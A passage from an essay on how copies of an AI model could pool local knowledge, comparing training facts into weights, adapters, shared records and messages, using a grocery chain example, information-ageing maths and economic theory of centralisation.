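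The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training text for each fact repeated a single statement, and 46% when the text consisted of 24 different examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. The researchers also trained the model to imitate the answers it gave when it had the fact in its context, which is the most direct way to move a fact from context into weights. The best version of this method answered 31% of the questions correctly. The original model scored 91% with the fact in its prompt, though under more lenient marking.

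In a further experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. This separated the effect of how the model learned the first fact from the effect of the later training. The table shows how often the model could still answer questions about the first fact.

| Training text for the first fact | Next ten facts repeated | Next ten facts varied |
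|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The text for the later facts made a large difference, but the text for the first fact made no clear difference. Training the model carefully on a fact about the Mill Road freezer would therefore not protect that fact from careless training on the Station Street door the next night.

Much of what the model forgot was still in the weights in some form. For facts the model could no longer answer any question about, the original statement kept a median of 69% of the probability it had gained in training. In about two thirds of its wrong answers about these facts, the model gave the fact it had learned most recently. A copy trained this way might answer a question about the freezer with a fact about the door, if that was the last thing it learned.

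These models are small, and the invented facts contradicted what they had already learned, which makes training harder. Repeating one statement also changed the weights more than training on varied examples did, so the size of the change may explain part of the difference. Developers of large models can reduce forgetting by mixing old training text with new, but they then have to train on far more text each time. Forgetting is still a reason to doubt that adding one instance's discovery to the weights every night would preserve all the earlier discoveries.

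### Room in the weights

A set of weights can also hold only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training models on random sequences. These contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits per weight for facts that a model can use flexibly, such as the capital of a country. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

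Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) introduced an open-weight model with 975 billion weights. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold between 1.95 and 3.5 trillion bits. We can estimate how long a million instances would take to fill that capacity by assuming that ordinary text has 3 bits of unpredictable content per token, that no two instances report the same thing, and that the weights start out empty. Each instance could contribute either a daily note of 1,000 tokens about what was new or everything it read and wrote that day, which might be a million tokens for a busy instance.

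| Daily contribution of each instance | Total per day | Time to fill the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A note of 1,000 tokens | 3 billion bits | 1.8 to 3.2 years |
| A full log of a million tokens | 3 trillion bits | 16 to 28 hours |

The weights already hold what the model learned in its original training. If a tenth of the space were free, the notes would fill it in two to four months and the full logs in less than three hours. But logs from a thousand similar shops repeat one another a great deal, and repeated content takes little extra room. The result depends mostly on how much of a log counts as worth keeping, which differs by a factor of a thousand between the notes and the full logs. The notes would take up only about 4 gigabytes a day in an ordinary database.

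Better methods may not let a model of a given size store many more facts. Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that reasoning and factual knowledge behave differently as models improve. Developers keep fitting the same reasoning ability into smaller models, because a procedure can become more compact. But a model has to store the year a particular museum opened, because it can't derive that from anything else. Li put 1,400 questions of varying obscurity to many models. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer ones did not answer significantly more questions than older ones of the same size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably give the field and one real work of a computer scientist whose papers had between 10 and 50 citations, and most of what happens in a shop is far more obscure than that.

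A model's limited capacity also affects how much local knowledge it keeps. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, models memorised their training text until they were full. As the amount of text grew beyond that point, they kept less about individual examples and more about patterns the examples shared. A model trained on too many freezer logs would tend to learn that freezers fail in humid weather but forget which ones had failed. This is a good way to produce general knowledge, but it discards the particulars, much as Hayek's statisticians did.

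### What averaging loses

A chain that does not want to send its logs to a central office can train in the shops instead. In federated averaging, which researchers at Google introduced in 2016, a server sends the current weights to every site. Each site *k* trains them on its own *n*ₖ examples and returns its new weights, *w*ₖ. The server then computes an average in which sites with more examples count for more:

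*w*ₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ

Here *n* is the total number of examples. The server sends out the result and the next round begins. Hinton's copies, which each apply the average of everyone's proposed changes, do nearly the same thing more often. Merging is a looser version, in which developers let copies train separately for a long time and then add their changes to the original weights *w*₀:

*w* = *w*₀ + Σₖ *λ*ₖ(*w*ₖ − *w*₀)

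The developer chooses how much each copy counts, *λ*ₖ. Setting it to *n*ₖ/*n* gives the same average as before.

Averaging works well when all the sites are learning the same thing, because their random errors cancel. It works badly when they need different answers to one question. Suppose the chain's model expects each shop to sell 50 boxes of ice cream this week, but Mill Road will sell 60 and Station Street 40. The first shop needs a correction of +10 and the second a correction of −10. If nothing in the input identifies the shop, the model has to apply one correction, *c*, to both, and its average squared error is

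½[(*c* − 10)² + (*c* + 10)²] = *c*² + 100

This is smallest when *c* is 0, so the model does best by still predicting 50, which is wrong by 10 boxes in both shops. Central training on both shops' logs gives this result, and so does averaging a copy that has learned +10 with a copy that has learned −10. Both corrections were accurate for their own shops, but the resulting model retains neither. If Mill Road supplied three times as many examples as Station Street, the correction would be (3 × 10 − 10)/4, or +5, and the forecast for Station Street would rise to 55, making it less accurate than before training.

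Putting the shop's name in the input removes the conflict, because the model can then learn +10 for Mill Road and −10 for Station Street. But the model may need a separate correction for each shop, and none of these will help with a new shop, unless the differences follow from something else in the input, such as whether there is a school nearby.

Averaging also makes separate corrections slow to learn. For example, a single weight might matter only when the input names Mill Road. In the first round, the Mill Road copy moves it from 0 to 10, the Station Street copy leaves it at 0, and the average is 5. The next two rounds bring it to 7.5 and 8.75. With a thousand shops of equal size, the first round brings it only to 0.01, and getting halfway takes 693 rounds, or nearly five months at Cursor's pace of five hours a round. The server could multiply the change by a thousand to compensate, but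 most weights in a real model affect many tasks, so it would also multiply changes that every shop had made. This is less of a problem for central training, which can keep returning to the Mill Road examples until the correction is right.

People's feedback often doesn't say when or where it applies. If the Mill Road manager writes "order more ice cream", she may mean this week, this shop, or every shop during a heatwave. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of learning from users. One message may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. The rest of an instance's context usually makes clear what the message refers to. But before the message can be used to train weights that a thousand shops share, a person or program has to decide how broadly it applies.

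### Separate weights for each site

The two shops would not conflict if each had its own weights. Thinking Machines sells a service for this called Tinker. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers bring their own data and decide how to reward or correct the model, while the company runs the computers. They can choose models with 4 billion to a trillion weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company says openly that this first model, Inkling, is not the strongest available, and is betting that businesses will prefer one they can customise. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a smaller successor in November.

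Training of this kind can be cheap. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, describes a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small customised a model with 4 billion weights, preparing the data, writing the tests, comparing training methods and correcting its own mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and cut the model's prediction error on new data by about 15%. If an AI can do most of the work, even a single shop might be able to afford its own customised model.

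In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2025) proposes customising models to individuals. Each model would keep training on one person's writing and choices, and ask questions where it is unsure, so that it comes to imitate that person's values and preferences. Cursor trains a single Composer model on everybody's use, but Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations whose code differs from the usual pattern.

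A customer does not need to change every weight to do this. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

*W* + (*a*/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much narrower tables, *r* is their width and *a* is a fixed scale. Only *B* and *A* change in training. Tan and colleagues found that adapters store between 2 and 3.4 bits for each weight they add. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, their smallest adapter added 1.15 million and stored about 2.3 million bits. One shop writing 3,000 bits of news a day would take two years to fill it. A million shops would fill a million adapters no faster, so separate training also eases the shortage of room.

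Training a separate adapter for each copy puts local knowledge into weights, but it loses several advantages of having identical copies. The Mill Road copy's adapter changes the keys and values it computes, so the Station Street copy can no longer reliably read its cache directly. Head office can't treat a disagreement between them as a sign that one has seen something the other hasn't, because they may have learned different habits. One customer's training also doesn't reach other customers. Thinking Machines promises never to train on what customers put into Tinker, so a discovery that one firm trains into its weights stays with that firm. When the developer releases a better base model, an adapter made for the old one does not fit, so the customer has to train again.

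The shops' adapters all modify the same base model, so a head-office copy could load Mill Road's adapter to answer a question about Mill Road and then switch to Station Street's. This means sending weights between places instead of messages, and the copy still has to choose which adapter to load, much as it would have to choose which records to search. It also depends on the adapter's owner to share it, which can reveal the data used to train it. Loading both adapters at once brings back the earlier problem. If one adds 10 boxes to every ice cream forecast and the other subtracts 10, a copy that adds the two together predicts 50 boxes, the same as the base model.

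## How long a report stays true

An adapter trained on a week of Mill Road's logs reflects the shop as it was that week. By the time a head-office copy loads it, a rival may have opened across the street. Messages, records and caches can go out of date in the same way.

Hayek described the economic problem as mainly one of "rapid adaptation to changes in the particular circumstances of time and place". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig read his argument as partly about how quickly information can travel. Their case for centralising depends on whether a head office can own and process local information. A head office could do both and still receive information that is no longer true.

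### A condition that drifts back to normal

Suppose Mill Road has 20 more boxes of ice cream than usual. On average a fraction *ρ* of that surplus remains after each hour, because the staff order less. Random events, such as a school trip or an early delivery, also remove or add boxes. If *x* is the deviation from the normal level and *w* is the effect of one hour's random events, then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *ρx*ₜ + *w*ₜ₊₁

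With *ρ* = 0.9, head office should expect a surplus of 18 boxes after one hour and 16.2 after two. In general, the best estimate from a report that is *d* hours old is the reported deviation times *ρ*ᵈ, because the random events average out to zero.

The error in that estimate comes entirely from events after the report. The latest hour's events count in full, those of the hour before have shrunk by a factor of *ρ*, and so on. If one hour's events have variance *S*, the average squared error is

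*S*(1 + *ρ*² + *ρ*⁴ + … + *ρ*²⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾) = *S*(1 − *ρ*²ᵈ) / (1 − *ρ*²)

The condition's own variance, *V*, is the same from one hour to the next, so *V* = *ρ*²*V* + *S*, which means that *S* = (1 − *ρ*²)*V*. The error is therefore

*V*(1 − *ρ*²ᵈ)

Without a report, head office would have to use the normal level as its guess, and its error would be *V*. The term in brackets is the share of that error that remains with a report. With *ρ* = 0.9, it is 19% one hour after the report, 72% after six hours and 99% after a day. With *ρ* = 0.999, it is only about 5% after a day and 29% after a week.

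Ornee and Sun (2019), in *Sampling for Remote Estimation through Queues*, use a continuous-time version of this model and suggest that it can describe exchange rates, the movement of drones, and liquid flowing in and out of a tank. The formula also works for some yes-or-no conditions. If a working door has a 1% chance of jamming in the next hour and a jammed door has a 9% chance of being fixed in that hour, *ρ* is 1 − 0.01 − 0.09, or 0.9. The formula fits Hayek's steamer less well, because knowing about the empty space becomes useless the moment the ship sails.

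The half-life *h*, the time in which a deviation shrinks by half on average, is easier to picture than *ρ*. It is 6.6 hours when *ρ* is 0.9 and 29 days when *ρ* is 0.999. In terms of the half-life, the remaining share is

1 − 4^(−*d*/*h*)

so a report has lost half its value when its age is only half the half-life. To keep the loss to 10%, the condition's half-life has to be about 13 times the delay.

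### What each channel can carry

Direct messages between copies take seconds. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements of OpenAI's model, lists 2.46 seconds before the first token at the lowest reasoning effort and about 50 tokens a second after that. A 100-token message therefore takes about 4.5 seconds to write. The receiver might take as long to respond, so the whole exchange would take roughly ten seconds, including transmission.

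An entry in a shared record ages until a copy reads it, so a copy that checks the record every hour may use an entry that is an hour old.

Retraining takes longer. Cursor's five-hour cycle is among the fastest, but each version stays in use until the next one is ready, when its newest data may be ten hours old. The leading general models are months behind. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists a training cutoff of 30 April 2026 and a launch on 8 September, 131 days later. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives a cutoff of 18 May for that model, which came out on 17 November, 183 days later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* puts the end of that model's training data in June 2026 and its release on 1 September, two to three months later.

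| Channel | Age of the fact | Remaining error, *ρ* = 0.9 | Remaining error, *ρ* = 0.999 | Half-life needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 10 seconds | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2 minutes |
| Shared record, checked hourly | 1 hour | 19% | 0.2% | 13 hours |
| Retraining at Cursor's pace | 5 hours | 65% | 1% | 2.7 days |
| GPT-6 Astra on its launch day | 131 days | 100% | 99.8% | 4.7 years |

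Direct messages are fast enough to report the space left on tonight's ship or the temperature of a failing freezer. A record updated hourly can include a door that will stay jammed until Friday. Retraining every few hours could keep up with a growing taste for darker bread, provided the training stores that fact in the weights. A leading model's weights are suited to knowledge that changes slowly, such as contract law, the rules of freight and the temperature at which food thaws.

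After launch day, the facts in a model's weights only get older. The newest facts in GPT-6 Astra's weights were 201 days old when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and a customer with a frozen model may go on using it for much longer.

### Where the time goes

The times in the table begin when a copy has something to report. The full delay begins when the condition changes, and includes noticing the change, writing the report, sending it, waiting in a queue, reading it and deciding what to do.

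Suppose the compressor in the Mill Road freezer stops, and the air inside takes 40 minutes to warm enough to set off the alarm. The copy there needs 5 seconds to write a report, and the network delivers it in a tenth of a second. A copy at head office receives 50 such reports an hour and needs a minute on average to read one and decide. It is busy five sixths of the time. If reports arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait as

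*us* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the time per report and *u* is the share of time the copy is busy. Here this is (5/6 × 60) / (1/6) seconds, or 5 minutes.

The chain could buy a faster link or a faster model. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes a mode in which GPT-6 Astra writes up to eight times faster than usual. The table compares a link ten times faster with a model eight times faster, assuming the model's speed-up applies to all of the copies' work.

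| Step | At first | Faster link | Faster thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| Writing | 5 s | 5 s | 0.6 s |
| Transmission | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 0.1 s |
| Queueing | 5 min | 5 min | 0.9 s |
| Reading and deciding | 1 min | 1 min | 7.5 s |
| Total | 46 min 5 s | 46 min 5 s | 40 min 9 s |

The faster link makes almost no difference, because transmission was already the shortest step. Faster thinking shortens three steps and nearly eliminates the queue, since reports rarely have to wait for a copy that is busy only a tenth of the time. The chain could also shorten the queue by starting a second copy at head office, which is much easier than training a second manager. But 40 minutes of the delay remain, because the model's speed doesn't affect how quickly the air in the freezer warms. A vibration sensor on the compressor would save more time than any improvement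 to the model.

Cursor's training similarly depends on waiting for users to respond. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect future agents to work alone for longer, with users checking the results only every few hours or less often. Faster training computers would not shorten that wait.

Sending more reports may make head office's information older if the reports have to queue. Ornee and Sun worked out the best policy for a sensor whose readings pass through a first-come, first-served queue. The sensor should wait until its last reading has arrived, then send a new one only when the centre's estimate is wrong by more than a set amount. In their calculations, this did better than either a fixed schedule or sending a new reading as soon as the last one arrived. The Mill Road copy has the same weights as the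 head office copy and has its own last report, so it can detect when head office's estimate is that far off.

### Combining many reports

Extra copies remove the queue when each report needs its own decision, but they help less when one decision depends on all the reports. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) describes an "iron law of delay", which says that a single decision can take into account only a limited amount of data no older than a given age, however many people share the work. If a person can combine at most *k* reports at a time, combining *n* reports takes at least log *n* / log *k* successive steps.

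In one example, each firm chooses the better of two projects. With one administrator per firm, all the firms can finish in one period, however many there are. If *n* firms merge and want the best *n* of all 2*n* projects, comparing two projects at a time takes more than log₂ *n* periods. For a million firms, that is at least 20 periods instead of one, even if they are all in the same place.

Copies of a large model can loosen this limit considerably. Suppose each manager can combine ten reports a day. A million reports would then take six days to pass through six levels of management. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's maximum input as 922,000 tokens, enough for about 6,000 reports of 150 tokens. Since copies often use very long contexts badly, suppose each one combines only 100 reports and takes a minute. A million reports then need three levels and three minutes. For a condition with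 *ρ* = 0.9, a six-day delay would make the reports worthless, while a three-minute delay would reduce their value by about 1%. Such speed is a large part of what Hayek's central board lacked, though the copies must still keep the facts that matter at each level.

### When distance sets the limit

For some decisions, even the transmission time is too long. Index futures trade on computers near Chicago, while the related shares trade on computers in New Jersey, about 1,200 kilometres away. Light takes 4 milliseconds to travel that far. A program in New Jersey can respond to a price there before a program near Chicago can receive it, so trading firms pay to put their machines in the same building as the exchange's. At 54 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra takes about 19 milliseconds to write one token. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports 750 tokens a second for another OpenAI model,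 which is still 1.3 milliseconds per token. The programs that respond first have to be much simpler than a language model and run at the exchange.

A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, the signal took about 11 minutes and the descent about 7. The rover was already on the ground when engineers learned that it had entered the atmosphere, so it had to steer itself during the descent. On the surface, it can drive at about 4 centimetres a second. When Mars is furthest away, it could travel more than 100 metres between sending a picture and receiving an instruction based on it.

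Copying weights would still help a rover on Mars, because engineers can install a skill before launch and the rover's copy can then use it without waiting for a signal from Earth.

### Forecasting instead of reporting

Predicting how local conditions will change reduces error, and a supporter of pooling could argue that a good enough model therefore does not need fresh reports. If head office assumed instead that the last report was still true, its average squared error would be 2(1 − *ρ*ᵈ)*V*. With *ρ* = 0.9, this is 94% of *V* after six hours and 184% after a day, compared with 72% and 99% for the best forecast. After 6.6 hours, head office would do better to ignore the report than to take it at face value.

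But the formula for the remaining error already assumes that head office makes the best possible forecast from the report, knowing *ρ* exactly and discounting the old figure by the right amount. The remaining error comes from events after the report, and further reasoning about the report cannot reveal them.

Head office can learn about some of those events from other sources. Van Zandt and Radner consider a case in which each shop's demand has a part common to all shops and a part of its own. A heatwave raises ice cream sales everywhere, while a school trip raises them only at Mill Road. Suppose each part accounts for half the variance and both have a *ρ* of 0.9. If head office always knows the current common part, the error from a six-hour-old report on Mill Road falls from 72% to 36%. Pooling improves the forecast because head office can infer the heatwave from other shops' recent reports.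 The gain still depends on fresh observations, and head office can't learn about the school trip from the other shops.

Regular cycles can make an older report more useful than a newer one. Shisher and Sun (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Aging*, give an example in which a condition depends slightly on its value one step earlier and strongly on its value four steps earlier:

*x*ₜ = 0.1*x*ₜ₋₁ + 0.8*x*ₜ₋₄ + *w*ₜ

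In Shisher and Sun's example, ignoring measurement noise, a single reading from one step ago leaves an error of 90% of the variance, while one from four steps ago leaves 32%. Similarly, last Saturday's bread sales may predict this Saturday's better than Friday's do. *Timely Communications for Remote Inference* (2024) therefore proposes letting the sender choose an older reading from a store of recent ones. The advantage of older data disappears once each report includes enough history. When a report contains the latest four readings, the error in the example is 31% and never falls as the report gets older.

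A good model can use every regularity in how Mill Road changes, and a rich enough record will contain most of those regularities. But Hayek's examples mostly concern departures from the regular pattern.

### When everyone speeds up

The remaining error depends only on the ratio of the delay to the half-life. Halving the delay has no lasting benefit if the half-life also halves, and AI may cause both changes.

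Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, makes this point about earlier information technology. In his model, the value of a central office's information is proportional to *b* raised to the power of the total delay. Like *ρ*² above, *b* is below 1 and is lower when conditions change faster. Faster managers have the same effect as a slower-changing world. But Van Zandt notes that when every firm processes information faster, each firm's surroundings also change faster, which works against the gain.

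Faster copies gain least on opportunities that other fast copies are also looking for. Suppose an instance at the dock can now report an empty hold in ten seconds instead of an hour. If every shipper has instances looking for empty holds, somebody may take the space within a minute, when it once stayed free all afternoon, and the faster report would lose much of its advantage. Faster copies gain most on conditions that physics or habit controls, such as the freezer's temperature, which nobody is competing to change.

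## Sending the facts to the decision or leaving the decision on the spot

The Mill Road copy can act on a warm freezer without waiting for a reply from head office. But it may cancel a delivery that shares a lorry with Station Street's, or claim the chain's only spare freezer when another shop needs it more. Head office can take the other shops into account if the facts reach it in time and in a usable form. The chain has to weigh the time and detail lost in sending the facts to head office against the benefit of deciding for all the shops together.

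### Ownership and effort

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this choice with a head office and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. They first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds. Owning a café strengthens a manager's position in that bargaining, because she could run it without the others, so ownership affects how much effort she thinks is worthwhile.

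Suppose one more hour of learning adds *v* to takings when a manager works with head office and only her own café is involved. If head office controls both cafés and runs them together, the hour adds *λv*, where *λ* is at least 1 and measures the gain from coordination. If she runs her café alone, the hour adds *αv*, where *α* is between 0 and 1.

The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. The managers cannot team up without head office. In a third of the orders a given manager joins last, and ownership makes no difference to what her effort adds. In a sixth of them she joins head office before the other manager does. In the remaining half, head office has not joined yet, so she is on her own. Leaving out the part that ownership does not affect, the extra hour earns her

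*λv*/6 if head office owns both cafés

*v*/6 + *αv*/2 if she owns her own café

She earns nothing alone in the first case because she would have no café to run. The first amount is larger when

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Head office also has a stronger reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership better. Central ownership can still be better at a lower *λ* if head office's extra effort outweighs what the managers hold back.

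For example, let *v* be £60 and *α* be 0.2, so *λ* has to exceed 1.6. If *λ* is 1.8, the extra hour earns the manager £18 under central ownership, which is more than the £10 + £6 = £16 it earns her if she owns her café.

This assumes that the manager's knowledge can move to head office. If it can't, the other café is useless to head office without its manager, so owning both cafés adds nothing to head office's partnership with either manager. *λ* then drops out of the comparison, and the manager earns £10 from the hour under central ownership and £16 under her own, however large the gain from coordination would have been. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

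Head office may also have more cafés than it can think about. If there are *N* similar cafés and it can process information about only *K* of them, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 1,000 cafés and *α* still at 0.2, *λ* must exceed about 1.2 if head office can process all of them, 2.4 if it can process half, and 12 if it can process only 100. A central AI that reads more reports therefore lowers this threshold considerably. But the formula assumes that head office keeps control of the cafés it has no time for, and that its partnership with their managers then produces nothing. If it returned those cafés to their managers, the threshold would be about 1.2 for each café it kept, by the same algebra. Limited capacity would then restrict how many cafés head office should run, without making central control a bad idea for those it kept.

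### Cookies, Walmart and the exceptions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take most of their evidence from shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. The system based these instructions on live forecasts of customer traffic. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, described the store manager's job as carrying out the plan rather than making it.

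Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating each store's restocking orders automatically and sharing live sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters chose which items each store would carry and in what quantities. Over roughly the same period, the share of American retail spending that went to firms with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

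These cases show that head offices were able to take over decisions that shop managers used to make, but they are weaker evidence of how much local knowledge reached head office. Big chains also grew because they could buy more cheaply and build better warehouses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't compare the cookie stores with similar ones whose managers still made the plan, and they accept that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

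Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several exceptions. People may remain better at reading a face or handling a rare case with little past data. Distance or a broken connection can prevent a local machine from consulting the center in time. The law may require a human to make or review a decision, or forbid a company to gather the data in one place. People may also prefer a human judge or pilot, and local control may have an advantage in turbulent periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

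Two of their remarks matter more for copies of a model. The first is that nobody can write instructions for every situation, even among machines, so an AI on the spot may need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens. The second is that head office's knowledge may also become easy to move. If head office can send it to the shops, local control becomes possible where it wasn't before.

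### Copies with one aim

The model depends on people working less hard when somebody else will take the proceeds. An instance at Mill Road studies its customers just as carefully when head office owns the freezer. Its operator decides how much processing it does, and can choose the same amount under either arrangement. If effort is the same under both, the condition on *λ* no longer determines which arrangement is better.

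It still applies to the people around the instances. A café owner who expects the chain to take her best recipe and give it to every other café has less reason to invent recipes, or to let an instance watch her cook. But a theory without bargaining suits the instances themselves better.

The economists Marschak and Radner (1958) were already working on team theory in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*. Team theory asks who should receive which facts and make which decisions, given that communication has a cost. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different things and may have different information. This definition fits two copies of a model in one grocery chain better than it fits most groups of people.

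Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, give a simple way to set the needs of each place against the need to act together. Suppose two shops choose delivery times *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the times that would suit them best are *θ*₁ and *θ*₂. The total cost is

(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² + (*d*₂ − *θ*₂)² + 2*δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

The first two terms measure how badly the times suit the shops. The last is a penalty for having the deliveries far apart, perhaps because one lorry makes both and has to wait in between. *δ* sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose that *δ* is ¼, and that Mill Road wants its delivery at 6:00 and Station Street at 10:00.

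| Plan | Mill Road | Station Street | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop suits itself | 6:00 | 10:00 | 8 |
| One time for both | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8 |
| Best compromise | 7:00 | 9:00 | 4 |

If each copy has both preferred times in its context and aims to lower the total cost, each can work out the best compromise on its own. A copy at head office can do the same, so it makes no difference where the calculation happens.

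Where the decision is made starts to matter when something changes after the messages have gone out. Suppose a member of staff at Mill Road oversleeps, and 7:00 becomes the best time there. If head office has already decided and doesn't hear about the change, the deliveries still come at 7:00 and 9:00, at a cost of 3. If the Mill Road copy decides for itself and expects Station Street to keep to 9:00, it moves its own delivery to 7:40, and the cost falls to 2.33. Telling everyone and replanning would give 7:45 and 9:15, at a cost of 2.25. Deciding on the spot therefore achieves almost nine tenths of the saving from replanning, without another message.

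A local copy that receives the same messages as head office can always make the decision head office would have made. It should choose differently only when it has a further fact that makes another decision better for the whole chain. So if the copies and head office share an aim and are equally skilled, deciding locally can do no worse than deciding centrally, provided the messages reach every shop and the copies don't get in one another's way.

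Copies of the same model may well get in one another's way. If two copies notice that a lorry is free at eight, both will probably try to book it because they share the same weights. A booking system that accepts only one request solves this without taking over the rest of the decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count fewer connections as an advantage of centralisation, since linking 1,000 shops to one hub takes 1,000 connections, whereas linking every shop to every other takes 999,000. But a shared record is also a hub, so the chain can save those connections and still leave the decisions in the shops.

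### When the aims differ slightly

Alonso and colleagues are mainly interested in managers who favour their own division. Each manager gives a weight *b* to the profits of his own division and 1 − *b* to those of the other. If *b* is ½, the managers tell the truth and every arrangement does equally well. If *b* is between ½ and 17/28 (about 0.61), it is better to let the managers decide, however much coordination matters. Letting head office decide is better only when *b* is higher than that and coordination is important enough.

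That is surprising, since one might expect a strong need for coordination to favour head office. The explanation is that biased managers exaggerate. With *b* at 0.6 and *δ* at ¼, a manager would like head office to believe that his local conditions are about 6% further from average than they are, and the other manager to believe that they are 35% further. As coordination becomes more important, head office pays less attention to local conditions, so managers exaggerate more to it. The two managers become more willing to listen to each other and exaggerate less to each other, and both figures approach 20%.

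Alonso and colleagues point to General Motors, where Alfred Sloan set up a committee in 1923 for engineers from different divisions to exchange ideas, while division heads kept full authority over their own divisions.

Firms have a reason to tolerate some bias in people, because a manager rewarded for his own division's results will work harder at it. Copies don't need that encouragement, so an operator can tell each one to maximise the profits of the whole chain. But the operator could recreate the bias by accident by telling an instance to maximise Mill Road's sales, which would give it a reason to overstate how badly Mill Road needed the spare freezer.

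### How much the others need to know

Sending every fact to every shop may also bring little benefit. In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, Arrow and Radner (1979) studied a team in which a central manager divides a resource among many processes and a local manager at each process makes a further decision. They compared two arrangements. The central manager has all the information in both, but the local managers have only their own in the first and all of it in the second. If local conditions are independent and follow the same statistical pattern, the extra communication adds almost nothing to average output in a large team.

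An example suggests why. Suppose each shop needs 100 boxes of ice cream on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the warehouse has 100 boxes per shop. The centre sees every shop's needs and spreads any shortage equally. Mill Road needs 130 boxes, and its copy of the model has to decide how many people should unload the delivery. If there are only two shops, the copy should expect 115 boxes, give or take 10, and would benefit from knowing what the other shop needs. If there are 1,000 shops, differences from the average nearly cancel, so the copy can expect 130 boxes, give or take 0.6, without hearing from the other shops.

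This result depends heavily on local demands being independent. When a heatwave raises demand everywhere, the warehouse falls short by an amount that the copy at Mill Road can't work out from its own customers. The copy then needs to know how scarce ice cream has become, but it still doesn't need 999 reports.

### Tin, lorries and internal prices

Hayek thought that the man on the spot needed to know how much harder or easier things had become to get compared with other things he uses. Almost anything that happens in the world might affect what he ought to do, but he need not know about most of it. It doesn't matter to him, for example, why people want more screws of one size than another, or why paper bags have become easier to get than canvas ones.

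Hayek gives the example of tin becoming scarcer, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. Users don't need to know which. The price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. Some of them switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too.

He also argued that a single mind with all the data would need something similar. It could not rework its entire plan after every small change, so it would give each scarce resource a number representing that resource's importance to the rest of the plan. If he was right, the central AI in Dwarkesh Patel's imagined firm would need internal prices even if it received every fact.

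A grocery chain could use internal prices to divide lorry space between its shops. Suppose the first crate is worth £60 to Mill Road and £40 to Station Street, and each further crate is worth £1 less to the shop that receives it. The lorry holds 80 crates. A program raises the internal price when the shops ask for more space than the lorry has, and lowers it when space is left over. Each shop's copy of the model orders until another crate is worth no more than the price. At £10, Mill Road takes 50 crates and Station Street takes 30, which fills the lorry. No other division of the space is worth more to the chain.

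If the chain then has to use a smaller lorry that holds 60 crates, the price rises to £20 and the shops take 40 and 20. Neither copy needs information about the lorry to place its order. If the Mill Road freezer fails while the big lorry is running, Mill Road orders nothing, and the price falls to zero because Station Street has no use for more than 40 crates. The Station Street copy can infer from the price that the lorry has spare space, without any information about the freezer.

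A price can also leave out too much. It shows how scarce something is, but not why or whether the shortage will last a day or a month. If both shops have the same make of freezer, the reason that space is free is worth more to Station Street than the space. Prices work best for interchangeable things that many shops use, such as space or boxes, and no price would warn anyone about an unreliable captain.

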